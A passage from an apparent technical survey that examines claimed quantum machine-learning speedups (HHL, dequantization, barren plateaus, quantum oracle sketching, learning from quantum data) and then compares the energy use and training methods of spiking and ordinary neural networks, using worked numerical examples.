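2. It applies an operation built from A, under which the piece along each eigenvector changes phase at a speed set by λ. A routine called phase estimation uses interference to write each λ into extra qubits.
3. It rotates one more qubit, the flag, so that the flag's amplitude for 1 is C/λ. The constant C keeps this amplitude from exceeding 1.
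4. It undoes step 2 and measures the flag. If the result is 1, the remaining qubits hold a state whose amplitudes are proportional to x. If it is 0, the computer starts again.

Suppose A has the rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), and b is (1, 0). A multiplies (1, 1) by 1 and (1, −1) by 0.5. Since b is 0.5 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (1, −1), dividing each part by its eigenvalue gives 0.5 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1), so x is (1.5, −0.5). With C = 0.5, the flag reads 1 in 62.5% of runs. Measuring the final state in those runs returns only a position, not the entries of x. The position is 1 with probability 90% and 2 with probability 10%, in proportion to the squares of 1.5 and −0.5.

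The running time grows as log(N) s²κ²/ε, where s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row, ε is the permitted error, and κ, the condition number, is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Conjugate gradient, a good classical method, takes about N s √κ log(1/ε) steps on matrices with positive eigenvalues. The table compares the two formulas, without constant factors, for a billion equations with s = 10 and ε = 0.01.

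| Condition number κ | HHL | Conjugate gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 × 10⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹¹ |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10¹¹ |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10¹³ | 4.6 × 10¹² |

Even in the middle row, the classical method is faster in practice. If each HHL step were a single error-corrected gate of 10 microseconds, 3 × 10⁹ steps would take more than eight hours, while a few GPUs can do 4.6 × 10¹¹ multiplications in seconds. HHL compares better as N grows, because a system a million times larger adds only about two thirds to its running time. *Quantum Linear System Solvers* (Morales, Pira and colleagues, 2024) reviews later algorithms whose running times depend less steeply on s, κ and ε. The running time probably has to grow at least in proportion to κ, because Harrow and colleagues proved that otherwise quantum computers could quickly solve every problem that needs only a modest amount of memory, which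 few experts believe.

Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd also gave a strong reason to think that no classical algorithm can match HHL on every sparse matrix. They showed how to turn any quantum program of T gates into a sparse linear system whose condition number is proportional to T. A classical method as fast as HHL on all such systems could therefore simulate any quantum computer efficiently.

### Getting data in and answers out

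HHL needs a well-conditioned matrix, and many matrices in practical problems are not. Multiplying the system by a second matrix, called a preconditioner, can sometimes lower the condition number κ. The problems with loading b and reading out x are harder to fix.

Preparing a quantum state that encodes an arbitrary list of n numbers takes at least about √n queries to the list. If the list has one nonzero entry, preparing the state and measuring it would find that entry, a search that takes about √n queries even with Grover's algorithm, the fastest quantum method possible. For a billion numbers, that means tens of thousands of queries at best, compared with the 30 or so steps of a logarithmic running time. Loading is fast only for special lists, such as those that a short formula generates.

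A limit on reading out comes from Holevo's bound, which Alexander Holevo proved in 1973. Suppose a sender chooses message x with probability pₓ and puts n qubits into the state ρₓ. Whatever measurement the receiver makes, the information I that it gives about the message obeys

I ≤ S(Σₓ pₓρₓ) − Σₓ pₓS(ρₓ) ≤ n bits

The entropy S of a quantum state measures how mixed the state is and never exceeds n for n qubits. The solution to a billion equations fits into the amplitudes of 30 qubits, but each run yields at most 30 bits. At 8 bits per unknown, recovering the whole solution would take at least about 270 million runs, which would eliminate HHL's advantage.

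The speedup therefore requires a question with a short answer. *New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010) gives the example of a solution in which every unknown is 1 or −1. The quantum state then allows a quick estimate of the fraction that are −1. Harrow and colleagues suggest comparing the long-run behaviour of two random processes. Each process has its own linear system, and a simple circuit can test how similar the two solution states are without reading out either one.

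Many quantum learning algorithms avoid the loading problem by assuming a quantum random access memory (QRAM). This device would look up many stored entries in superposition, turning a state Σᵢ aᵢ|i⟩ into Σᵢ aᵢ|i⟩|dᵢ⟩, where dᵢ is the entry at address i. In the usual design, the address travels down a binary tree of quantum switches. The tree for a billion entries has 30 levels, so a lookup is fast, but it needs about a billion switches. An address in superposition can take every path at once, so all the switches must preserve quantum states.

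An error-corrected machine must continuously check for and decode errors across the whole QRAM tree. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, point out that the classical processors needed to sustain a QRAM could often solve the original problem directly. A machine can instead read through the data with a long circuit, without the tree. This takes few qubits, but each lookup needs a number of gates roughly proportional to the size of the data, which cancels an exponential saving in time.

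### Tang's recommendation algorithm

Even ignoring the resources QRAM needs, the quantum advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the comparison is fair only if the classical computer gets an equally convenient memory. Ewin Tang set out to prove that a quantum recommendation algorithm by Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash was exponentially faster than any classical one. Instead, *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2018) presented a classical algorithm that, given such a memory, nearly matched it.

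The task is to recommend products from a table in which each row holds one user's ratings. Such tables are often close to low rank, meaning that a small number k of taste patterns account for most of the ratings. The quantum algorithm projects a user's row onto those patterns and measures the result, which returns a product with probability proportional to the square of its predicted rating.

Kerenidis and Prakash proposed storing each row of ratings in a tree that lets a quantum computer load it quickly. For ratings of 2, 1, 0 and 2, the leaves of the tree hold the squares 4, 1, 0 and 4, the next level holds the sums 5 and 4, and the top holds 9. The quantum computer uses these sums to set the rotations that prepare the state. Tang noticed that a classical computer can use the same tree to draw random samples. It goes left with probability 5/9 and then to the first product with probability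 4/5, so it picks that product with probability 4/9, the same as when measuring the quantum state. For a million products, this takes 20 random choices.

Tang's algorithm uses such samples throughout:

1. It picks a limited number of rows and columns at random, favouring those with large entries, and forms a small matrix from them. The size of this matrix does not depend on the number of users or products.
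2. It works out the main patterns of the small matrix. They give a compact description of the patterns in the full table, as combinations of the sampled rows.
3. For the user who needs a recommendation, it estimates the overlap between that user's row and each sampled row.
4. It turns the overlaps into weights for the sampled rows and draws a product from their weighted sum. To do this it draws a product from one of the rows and accepts or rejects it with a probability that corrects the bias.

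Step 3 works because the algorithm can estimate a full sum from a few samples. To estimate the overlap of the row x = (2, 1, 0, 2) with the row y = (1, 1, 1, 0), it draws position j with probability xⱼ²/9 and records 9yⱼ/xⱼ. The result is 4.5 with probability 4/9, 9 with probability 1/9 and 0 with probability 4/9. The average is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, the exact overlap.

Like that of its quantum counterpart, the algorithm's running time depends on the size of the table only through its logarithm. But the proved bound also grows roughly as k¹²/ε¹², where k is the number of patterns and ε is the error, so 10 patterns and an error of 0.1 give 10²⁴ steps before any constants. Tang called the algorithm impractical as it stood but expected the true exponents to be much smaller. It mainly affected theory, by removing one of the best examples of an exponential quantum speedup in machine learning. Tang recommended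 comparing any quantum algorithm that assumes easy state preparation with a classical algorithm that has this kind of sampling.

### What remains after dequantization

Dequantization means finding a classical algorithm that nearly matches a quantum one. Later work dequantized principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main patterns in data, and a broad family of other quantum algorithms for low-rank matrices. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) established how large the remaining gap is. The paper measures a matrix by ρ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, divided by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A matrix with few important patterns has a small ρ.

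For a fixed condition number and error, the number of queries needed to solve a dense linear system grows roughly as ρ for quantum algorithms and as ρ⁴ for the best classical sampling algorithms. Chakrabarti and colleagues proved that, on the hardest matrices, no classical sampling algorithm can improve on ρ⁴ by more than a logarithmic factor. OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Sol found the main proof. The team at JPMorganChase verified it, extended it with the help of AI models and rewrote it for human readers.

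In their study of error-corrected machines, Babbush and colleagues considered a fourth-power gap promising. But the proof counts only queries, not the cost of building the memory that answers them. In the hardest cases ρ is about √n for an n × n matrix, so the classical algorithm reads nearly all n² entries while the quantum one makes about √n queries. If a classical machine reads 10¹² entries a second and a quantum query takes 10 milliseconds, both take about 20 seconds at n ≈ 4.6 million. At that size, the quantum computer would need a QRAM with about 20 trillion entries.

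HHL itself has not been dequantized, because its running time on sparse matrices does not depend on ρ. Any well-conditioned n × n matrix has a ρ of at least √n/κ, so the sampling algorithms cannot solve large sparse systems in logarithmic time. An exponential advantage remains possible for sparse, well-conditioned systems if the data can be loaded efficiently and the required output is short. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* by Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026) reports that practical advantages often shrink when researchers count all the resources a real problem requires, because of either data loading or the condition number.

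### Quantum neural networks and barren plateaus

Another line of research gives up on hand-designed algorithms and trains a quantum circuit as engineers train a neural network. The circuit's gates have adjustable angles θ. The quantum computer runs the circuit many times to estimate a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing, and a classical computer changes the angles to reduce it. The loss usually has the form

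ℓ(θ) = Tr[U(θ) ρ U(θ)† O]

The formula gives the average result of measuring the quantity O after the circuit U(θ) acts on the input state ρ (not the ρ of the previous part).

Training follows the slope of the loss, but in many quantum models the slope almost vanishes as qubits are added, a problem called a barren plateau. Formally, the variance of the loss over random angles shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits n. A model avoids the plateau if the variance stays above 1 divided by some polynomial in n.

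In a simple model, each of n qubits starts at 0 and turns by its own angle θᵢ. The machine measures them all and scores +1 if the number of ones is even and −1 if it is odd. The average score is cos θ₁ × cos θ₂ × … × cos θₙ, and its slope with respect to θ₁ is −sin θ₁ × cos θ₂ × … × cos θₙ. If the angles are random, the square of each sine or cosine averages 1/2, so the average squared slope is 1/2ⁿ. Estimating a slope of size δ from scores of ±1 takes roughly 1/δ² runs.

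| Qubits | Typical slope | Runs to detect it | Time at 10 microseconds a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 1,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| 20 | 0.001 | 1 million | 10 seconds |
| 50 | 0.00000003 | 10¹⁵ | over 350 years |

A GPU training an ordinary network does not face this cost, because it calculates the slopes directly instead of estimating them from random measurements.

If the machine measures only the first qubit, the plateau disappears. The average score is cos θ₁, and the average squared slope is 1/2 for any number of qubits. But the other qubits no longer affect the average score, which a pocket calculator can compute.

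### The simulability argument

Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues argue in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) that something similar happens in most models that provably avoid barren plateaus. The loss compares the input state with the measured quantity after the circuit has transformed it, and each has 4ⁿ components. Two generic objects in such a large space barely overlap, so the loss is nearly the same for almost every choice of angles. The known remedies restrict the relevant part of the calculation to a number of components that grows only polynomially with n. A classical computer can then store those components and calculate the loss.

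One remedy uses a shallow circuit and measures a single qubit. With 1,000 qubits in a line and 10 layers of gates between neighbours, only about 20 qubits can influence the measured one. A classical computer can ignore the rest and track about a million (2²⁰) amplitudes. If the input state is complicated, a quantum computer may first have to measure the relevant part of that state, but all the training can then run on classical hardware.

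Cerezo and colleagues found classical simulations for 11 families of models without barren plateaus. For six of them, the simulation works at any setting of the angles. For the other five, it works for most random settings, so it could fail if training moved the angles to unusual values. The group also tested the argument on quantum convolutional networks, one of the most popular designs. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Researchers show some quantum learning models are classically simulable* (2026), a classical substitute matched or beat the standard quantum networks on every benchmark dataset, in simulations of up to 1,024 qubits. The benchmarks may have been too easy, which could partly explain this result.

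A classical model can also replace a quantum one without simulating the circuit. Masot-Llima, Gil-Fuster and colleagues (2025), in *Prospects for quantum advantage in machine learning from the representability of functions*, separate the question of whether a classical computer can evaluate every function the circuit could learn from the question of whether it can work out which function a given set of circuit angles produces. If only the evaluation is easy, classical computers cannot simulate the circuit efficiently, but researchers can still train a classical model, called a surrogate, that covers the same functions. Sweke, Recio-Armengol and colleagues (2025), in *Potential and limitations of random Fourier features for dequantizing quantum machine learning*, found the exact conditions under which one such surrogate, a sum of randomly chosen waves, provably predicts numerical values as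 well as the quantum model.

### Trainable models with a proven advantage

The simulability argument does not cover all models, as Cerezo and colleagues acknowledge. They built an artificial counterexample from a cryptographic problem. They also note that a polynomial-time simulation may still be too slow to use, and that a good starting point might allow training to succeed where random ones fail. In *On the relation between trainability and dequantization of variational quantum learning models*, Gil-Fuster, Gyurik and colleagues (2024) proved that some models are both trainable and impossible to dequantize, assuming that certain quantum functions are hard to compute classically. They construct these models by building in such a function.

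*Arbitrary Polynomial Separations in Trainable Quantum Machine Learning* (Anschuetz and Gao, 2024) proves a quantum advantage without assuming anything about computational hardness. Anschuetz also co-wrote the simulability article. The quantum model reads a sequence one token at a time, as a language model does, and keeps its memory in n quantum units. At each step it applies a gate to k of the units and measures a property of k units to produce the next output. A classical network that does the same task needs a memory of at least C(n, k) − 1 numbers, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 100 units and k = 3, that is 161,699 numbers. The bound covers transformers, the networks behind today's language models, if they meet mild smoothness conditions.

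The proof uses a property called contextuality. Quantum mechanics allows nine measurements, arranged in a 3 × 3 square, that each give +1 or −1. The three results multiply to +1 in every row and in the first two columns, but to −1 in the last column. No fixed list of nine results can do this, because the product of all nine would be +1 when multiplied by rows and −1 when multiplied by columns. A classical network with too little memory must treat some different sequences as the same. Anschuetz and Gao use such squares to construct a continuation on which the network must make an error.

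The advantage applies only to running a trained model. Training can be done on a classical computer, in time that grows as n^(2.8k) for each step of the sequence. For n = 100 units and k = 3, that is about 10¹⁷ operations per step, while the 161,699 numbers that the quantum model avoids storing would fill less than a megabyte. Raising k to 5 increases the saving to 75 million numbers, or 300 megabytes, and the training to 10²⁸ operations. The task is also artificial, since it consists of reproducing the outputs of such a quantum model, and the proof assumes noiseless hardware.

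Generative models, which produce new examples instead of labels, offer a similar way around barren plateaus. Training some of them requires only averages over a few qubits, which a classical computer can calculate. Using the trained model requires sampling all the qubits, which can be far harder to simulate classically. Tomašev and colleagues report that a team including their co-author McClean has proved and demonstrated an advantage for trainable generative models that classical computers cannot match. Zhao and colleagues, however, cite this result and Anschuetz and Gao's as speedups for highly contrived problems.

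Many other proofs depend on unproved assumptions. *Quantum machine learning advantages beyond hardness of evaluation* (2025) reviews several that hold only if some problems that quantum computers solve quickly are hard for classical computers, even when the classical computers are given extra information prepared in advance for each input size. In most of these cases, the classical learner fails because it cannot compute the learned rule on new inputs, so the proofs do not show that finding the rule is hard.

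### Quantum oracle sketching

Zhao and colleagues considered a different resource, memory. They proved that a small quantum computer can learn from a stream of ordinary data in a way that would require exponentially more memory on a classical machine. The proof does not assume that any problem is computationally hard, so it would hold even if classical computers could solve every problem as quickly as quantum ones. Six of the seven authors list an affiliation with Google Quantum AI or Oratomic, which both develop quantum computers. This does not affect whether the proofs are correct, but it is a reason to look closely at the choice of tests and the methods used for comparison.

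Quantum oracle sketching replaces QRAM. The quantum computer receives data items one at a time, uses each for a small rotation and then discards it. Suppose the data describe a function f that assigns 0 or 1 to each of N positions, and a quantum algorithm needs to flip the sign of the amplitude at every position where f is 1. Each item gives a random position x and the value f(x). If f(x) is 1, the computer rotates the phase of the amplitude at x by πN/M, where M is the total number of items, and leaves the other amplitudes alone. Each position comes up about M/N times, so the rotations at a position where f is 1 add up to about π, which flips the sign.

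With N = 1,000 positions and M = 1,000,000 items, each position comes up about 1,000 times, and each item adds a turn of π/1,000. Chance makes the counts vary by about 3%, so the flips are slightly wrong. The resulting error is provably only about N/M, because rotations at different positions act on separate amplitudes and do not disturb one another. For rotations in general, the error grows as N²/M, which would cancel any advantage. An algorithm that makes Q queries with total error ε needs about NQ²/ε items. The Q² scaling is provably optimal, and the technique extends to the vectors and matrices used in linear algebra.

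To prove that classical machines need more memory, the authors scattered each useful piece of information across blocks of N noisy items. A machine with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits from one block to the next. After M items it has crossed about M/N boundaries, so it has collected at most about SM/N bits. If the task requires Q_C classical queries' worth of information, then

M × S ≥ constant × N × Q_C

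A classical machine that receives only as many items as the quantum computer, about NQ², needs at least about Q_C/Q² bits of memory. For some problems, such as Forrelation (deciding whether one function matches the frequency pattern of another), Q is a small constant while Q_C is nearly N. The quantum computer then needs a number of qubits that grows only as a power of log N, while the classical machine needs nearly N bits.

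The same gap holds for solving linear systems, sorting items into two classes with a linear rule, and finding the main pattern in a dataset. In each case the data must be sparse and well behaved. For example, the linear systems must be well conditioned, and the classifier only has to label items that lie clearly on one side of the boundary. If the data drift over time while the underlying rule stays the same, a classical machine with too little memory also needs superpolynomially more items (the number grows faster than any power of N).

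Reading out the result could have been another bottleneck. The algorithm avoids this by measuring many copies of the solution state in a way that keeps the signs of its entries, then storing the results as a small classical model that can label any number of new sparse items. This is consistent with Holevo's bound because the model keeps only the information needed for predictions, not the full dataset.

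The researchers estimated the memory saving on real data. The tasks included sorting film reviews from the Internet Movie Database into positive and negative, and finding the main pattern in measurements of gene activity in single blood cells. For the same accuracy, quantum oracle sketching needed fewer than 60 logical qubits. Classical streaming methods, which also process items one at a time, needed about 10,000 times as much memory, and methods that store the dataset needed about a million times as much. The researchers predicted the accuracy of the quantum circuits from theory, without simulating them in full, and allowed every method all the data and time it needed. They compared quantum oracle sketching with general-purpose classical algorithms and left comparisons with methods tailored to each dataset for later work.

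The count treats one logical qubit as one stored number, although a logical qubit may need hundreds or thousands of physical ones. Sixty qubits times a million is 60 million numbers, or about 240 megabytes at 4 bytes each, which fits easily in a phone. A quantum computer would be useful only where classical memory ran out, and its running time grows at least in proportion to the data. The table shows how long one pass over the data would take if there were as many items as values to store and each item needed only one 10-microsecond gate.

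| Classical memory to exceed | Numbers stored | One pass on a quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| 240 megabytes (the tests) | 60 million | 10 minutes |
| 80 gigabytes (one H100 GPU) | 20 billion | 2.3 days |
| 10 petabytes (a large supercomputer) | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | about 800 years |

Real runs would take longer. With 100 queries and a permitted error of 0.1, the formula NQ²/ε gives 100,000 times the number of items. Many of the rotations could run in parallel, which the authors suggest might shorten the time dramatically, but they have not yet designed a circuit that does this. They acknowledge that a classical machine with enough memory for the problem has a comparable running time in theory and may be faster in practice.

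The most likely uses are therefore data streams too large to store, such as those from particle colliders or radio telescopes. However, the proof of the classical memory limit relies on specially constructed data, and a classical method that exploits regularities in a real stream may need much less memory. The proofs also cover only linear tasks, which exclude training a deep neural network, whose weights a computer must store and update throughout.

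### Learning from quantum data

Loading is not an obstacle when the data are already quantum states, for example from a quantum sensor or a sample of an exotic material. Most experiments measure each state as it arrives and analyse the results on a classical computer. A quantum computer could instead store several copies of a state and process them together before measuring anything. Zhao et al. and Tomašev et al. both cite proofs that this can exponentially reduce the number of copies needed, no matter how much classical computing power is available to analyse the measurements.

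Sitan Chen, Jordan Cotler, Hsin-Yuan Huang and Jerry Li proved that an experimenter who measures one copy of an unknown n-qubit state at a time needs a number of copies that grows as 2ⁿ to learn the sizes of all its Pauli properties. There are 4ⁿ of these properties. Each is a product of single-qubit measurements, each along one of three perpendicular directions (X, Y or Z), possibly with some qubits left out. Measuring a qubit along X destroys the information about Z, so a single copy can reveal only a few of the properties.

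Measuring two copies of the state together removes this conflict. Swapping the order in which X and Z act on a qubit changes the sign of the result. If X acts on both copies and Z acts on both copies, swapping them changes the sign twice, which leaves the result the same. All the doubled properties can therefore be measured at once, and the average of each is the square of the property for a single copy. The number of copies needed then grows only in proportion to n. For 50 qubits, 2ⁿ is about 10¹⁵, whereas the two-copy method needs a few hundred copies multiplied by a factor that depends on the required precision.

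These proofs apply much more directly to physics experiments than to today's AI, which trains mostly on text, images and other classical data. Tomašev and colleagues add that many of the proved advantages concern theoretical constructions, and that researchers have struggled to establish one on a real problem. Even so, Tomašev and colleagues recommend that quantum machine learning concentrate on scientific problems with quantum data, which would avoid most of the work of loading data. Adding data from a quantum computer to a classical training set can also help classical models, and provably lets some of them learn things they could not compute without it.

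## Calculations of energy use and learning in spiking networks

Supporters of neuromorphic hardware claim that it does the same work as a GPU with less energy, not that it needs exponentially fewer steps, so their case relies less on proofs. Many papers on spiking networks support the energy claim with a calculation instead of a measurement, and the result depends heavily on what the calculation includes.

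### Counting synaptic operations

*NAVIR* (2026), a paper on speech recognition for robots, describes the usual method as a standard in the field. The method counts one multiply-add per connection in an ordinary network and one addition per synaptic operation in a spiking one. If the spiking network runs for T time steps and r is the firing rate, the fraction of neurons that spike in one step, each synapse makes T × r additions on average. For a network with M connections, the two energies are

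E_ordinary = M × E_multiply-add

E_spiking = M × T × r × E_add

The energy figures for each operation usually come from *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)* (Horowitz, 2014), a lecture by a Stanford electrical engineer. *Quantized Neural Networks* (2016) reproduces these figures, which are rough values for chips made with a 45-nanometre process. A 32-bit addition uses 0.9 picojoules and a 32-bit multiplication uses 3.7, so a multiply-add uses 4.6. *Fire on Motion* (2026), a recent paper on recognising actions in video, uses these figures.

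With 4 time steps and a firing rate of 0.2, each synapse makes 0.8 additions on average, which use 0.72 picojoules. The ordinary network uses 4.6 picojoules per synapse, so the spiking network appears to use 6.4 times less energy.

### Adding the cost of memory

This count leaves out the energy needed to bring the weights to the arithmetic circuits. By Horowitz's figures, reading 64 bits from an 8-kilobyte memory uses 10 picojoules, more than twice as much as the multiply-add. The table adds 10 picojoules per operation for this fetch to both networks' totals, then repeats the comparison with 8-bit numbers, for which an addition uses 0.03 picojoules and a multiplication 0.2. The last column gives the break-even firing rate, below which the spiking network uses less energy.

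| What the count includes | Ordinary network, per synapse | Spiking network, per synapse | Saving | Break-even firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic | 4.6 pJ | 0.72 pJ | 6.4 times | spiking always cheaper |
| 32-bit arithmetic and a fetch | 14.6 pJ | 8.72 pJ | 1.7 times | 33% |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 0.23 pJ | 0.024 pJ | 9.6 times | spiking always cheaper |
| 8-bit arithmetic and a fetch | 10.23 pJ | 8.02 pJ | 1.3 times | 25% |
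| The same, if the ordinary network skips the 80% of its inputs that are zero | 2.05 pJ | 8.02 pJ | none (3.9 times worse) | 5% |

When fetching weights from memory takes most of the energy, the kind of arithmetic hardly matters. The saving approaches 1/(T × r), which is 1.25 here, and a spiking network that makes more than one addition per synapse uses more energy than a conventional one. The 8-bit rows are sensitive to the width of the addition and the number of weights used from each memory read. *Zephyr* (2026), an audio-denoising system, pairs 8-bit multiplication with 32-bit addition, which takes 0.1 picojoules. This pairing would cut the arithmetic saving from 9.6 times to 3.8. A chip that used all eight of the 8-bit weights in each 64-bit read would use only 1.25 picojoules per weight to fetch them, and the saving with memory included would be 1.4 times instead of 1.3.

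The last row is the hardest for spiking networks because ordinary networks often output exact zeros, and a chip can skip the work for them. If 20% of the inputs are active, each of these must spike at least once in the four steps to register, so the firing rate lies between 5% and 20%. The break-even rate is also about 5%, so the spiking network can at best match the ordinary network's energy use.

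A spiking neuron must also read and write its potential at every step. At 10 picojoules per access, this uses 80 picojoules per neuron over four steps. Spread over 1,000 inputs, that is a negligible 0.08 picojoules per synapse, but for a neuron with nine inputs, as in some filters of image networks, it is 8.9 picojoules per synapse. This alone would make the spiking network in the second row use more energy than the ordinary one.

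Some authors who use the simple count acknowledge its limits. *GC-LIF* (2026) lists what its estimate omits, including all memory traffic, control circuits, the overhead of exploiting sparsity and static power, and calls the result an optimistic bound for the spiking side. *SpikeQ* (2026) uses a fuller formula, which in simplified form is

E = S × (e_add + b × e_read + e_spike) + P × T × e_neuron

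S is the number of synaptic operations, b the number of bits in a weight, and P the number of neurons. Each synaptic operation uses energy to perform an addition, read a weight and send a spike. Each neuron uses energy for upkeep at every step, whether or not it spikes.

### Comparisons with equally capable networks

A fair comparison also needs a non-spiking network of similar ability. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) pairs each spiking network with a non-spiking "twin" of the same structure. In the common scheme called rate coding, a neuron conveys a number by how often it spikes. Over T steps it can spike between 0 and T times, which gives T + 1 possible values. A non-spiking network can represent these in about log₂(T + 1) bits, so a spiking network needs 15 steps to convey what its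 twin represents in 4 bits.

Their energy model includes arithmetic, weight reads, membrane potentials and traffic between cores. The spiking network's break-even firing rate was 10.4% at two time steps and 5.7% at five, assuming 4-bit weights, 4,096 inputs per neuron and an equivalent non-spiking network whose activations are 80% zeros. They describe four time steps and a 10% firing rate as typical of well-known spiking networks.

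Yan and colleagues then ran real networks, recorded how often the neurons spiked and put those rates into the model. They compared 12 spiking versions of VGG16, an image network, with their non-spiking counterparts. Only one spiking version used less energy, by about 1%. It ran for three steps and classified 82% of images correctly. With seven steps it reached 93%, but used 2.2 times as much energy as its counterpart. A spiking version of the language model Llama-2, with 7 billion parameters and 15 steps, used 3.8 times as much energy as the non-spiking version.

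The result depends mainly on how much energy it takes to send a spike. The model assumes 3 picojoules per spike for each hop between cores, a figure derived from Intel's Loihi, but only 0.25 picojoules per bit when a core sends all its values in a steady stream. Spikes need more energy because each travels as a separate message. When the researchers set the two values equal, the spiking network used less energy in all 12 comparisons. It used less in 11 when spikes needed four times as much energy, and in one at the original twelvefold difference. Changing the model's energy values by 50% in either direction moved the 5.7% threshold to between 3.4% and 10.8%, so the exact threshold is uncertain, and better on-chip networks could change the result. The model also ignores control circuits, and Yan and colleagues think this omission may slightly favour the spiking network.

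*STEP* (2025), a benchmarking platform for spiking transformers, comes to a similar result with a different model. It estimates the energy that three transformers of the same size need for one input:

| Transformer | Arithmetic | Memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers | 41.77 mJ | 1.39 mJ | 43.16 mJ |
| Few-bit (quantized) numbers | 16.34 mJ | 0.17 mJ | 16.51 mJ |
| Spiking | 11.57 mJ | 5.59 mJ | 17.16 mJ |

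The spiking transformer uses 60% less energy than the 32-bit one and 4% more than the quantized one. It uses a lot of energy on memory because it stores every potential as a 32-bit number and accesses it at each step. If 8 bits were enough, the total would fall to about 13 millijoules, a fifth less than the quantized transformer uses. The memory column also leaves out the energy used to read weights, which might change the ranking again.

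*Joint A-SNN* (2023) reaches the opposite conclusion. It assumes that moving 64 bits takes 10 to 100 picojoules and finds that its spiking networks move slightly more data than ordinary ones but still use less energy overall. Such totals depend on how each study represents the ordinary network's numbers, as the first two rows of the *STEP* comparison show. They are also all calculated from energy models. *Energy efficiency analysis of Spiking Neural Networks for space applications* (2025) calls the number of spikes only a very rough guide to energy, because the same number of spikes produces very different numbers of synaptic operations in networks with different connections.

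### When spiking hardware should win

Sparse activity helps most if it lowers the total number of spikes per input, not just the rate per step. One way to do this is to let each neuron spike at most once and encode its value in the spike's timing. When Yan and colleagues put this code into their model, the spiking network used less energy in seven of the 12 VGG16 cases, up from one. Sparse codes can reduce accuracy, however. *STEP* tested three spiking transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They classified about 95% of the images correctly when the whole image was presented at every step, but only 82% to 86% with three sparser codes.

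Spiking networks should also do better on data that arrive over time. A photograph has to be shown to the network several times, and each repetition uses energy without adding information. A microphone or motion sensor supplies new data at every step, so the network makes one pass per sample, as an ordinary network would. Using one step instead of four raises the break-even rate in the last row of the first table from 5% to 20%.

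Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok (2026), in *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs and SNNs*, studied such time-series data and concluded that ordinary networks are more efficient only in specific cases. They measured energy relative to capacity, the complexity of the functions a network can represent. An ordinary network divides its inputs into regions and applies one linear formula in each. With L layers of w units, it can have at most 2^(Lw) regions, while a spiking network can have at most 2^(Tw), whatever its depth.

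A network can score as more efficient on this measure while using far more energy. In one of the researchers' base cases, the spiking network has one layer of 15 neurons, half of them silent, and runs for 100 steps, while the ordinary network has five layers of 15 units. By their formulas, the spiking network uses about 14 times as much energy. It still counts as more efficient because its capacity limit has an exponent 20 times as large (1,500 against 75). Real networks may not come near these limits. In the researchers' own tests on randomly initialised networks, the number of regions grew much faster with width in ordinary networks than in spiking ones.

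The weights must also fit on the chip. A 32-bit read from ordinary main memory uses 640 picojoules, according to the version of Horowitz's table that Vivienne Sze of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presents. Fetching weights from there would reduce the saving in the worked example to the minimum of 1.25 times. Large language models do not fit, as the earlier estimate of more than 2,000 Loihi chips for 70 billion parameters indicates. Keeping weights in place also lets a spiking network read a weight once and use it for all its time steps. Yan and colleagues counted this benefit in full for their VGG16 networks, and the spiking versions still used more energy in 11 cases.

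### Why spiking networks are hard to train

Engineers train ordinary networks by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much a small change in each weight would alter the error. Spikes make this calculation fail. The example neuron in the first section had a potential of 0.85 after its second step and a threshold of 1. Raising the second weight from 0.4 to 0.41 would have lifted the potential to 0.86 without making the neuron spike. The neuron's output has a slope of zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it jumps from 0 to 1 and the slope is infinite, and backpropagation can't learn from either value.

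The neuron's past also matters, since a spike at step 3 can affect an error at step 1,000. Backpropagation through time handles this by treating every step as another layer, so it must store the network's state at every step. Memory use therefore grows with the length of the input, and *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) notes that this limits the method to short sequences. For a million neurons, each storing 4 bytes per step, 4 steps need 16 megabytes and 1,000 steps need 4 gigabytes.

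Neuromorphic chips also restrict learning because a synapse has access only to the spikes that pass through it and the state of the neuron it feeds. Backpropagation needs errors from later layers, multiplied by weights stored in other cores, and sending these across the chip would lose much of the benefit of local memory.

Many researchers avoid the difficulty of training a spiking network directly by training an ordinary network and converting it. *Comparison of Artificial and Spiking Neural Networks on Digital Hardware* (Davidson and Furber, 2021) describes this conversion as simple for rate-coded networks. But because it uses rate coding, a converted network needs more steps to convey the original network's values precisely.

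### Surrogate gradients

Researchers can also train a spiking network directly by using a surrogate gradient. The network runs with real spikes, but in the backward calculation the researchers replace the useless slope with a smooth bump centred on the threshold. One common choice, for a threshold of 1, is

ψ(V) = 1 / (1 + 10|V − 1|)²

The surrogate slope is 0.16 for a potential of 0.85 and 0.03 for a potential of 0.5, so neurons that nearly fired, or only just fired, receive the largest corrections. Training with surrogate slopes often works well in practice, but it is not guaranteed to reduce the network's error because the calculation does not give the error's true slope.

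Surrogate gradients solve only one problem in training spiking networks, which is that the spike threshold has no useful gradient. The method still has to store past states and pass errors between layers, so networks are normally trained on GPUs, which must process every time step and gain little when neurons don't spike. Any energy savings then apply to running the trained network, not to training it.

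### Learning with local signals

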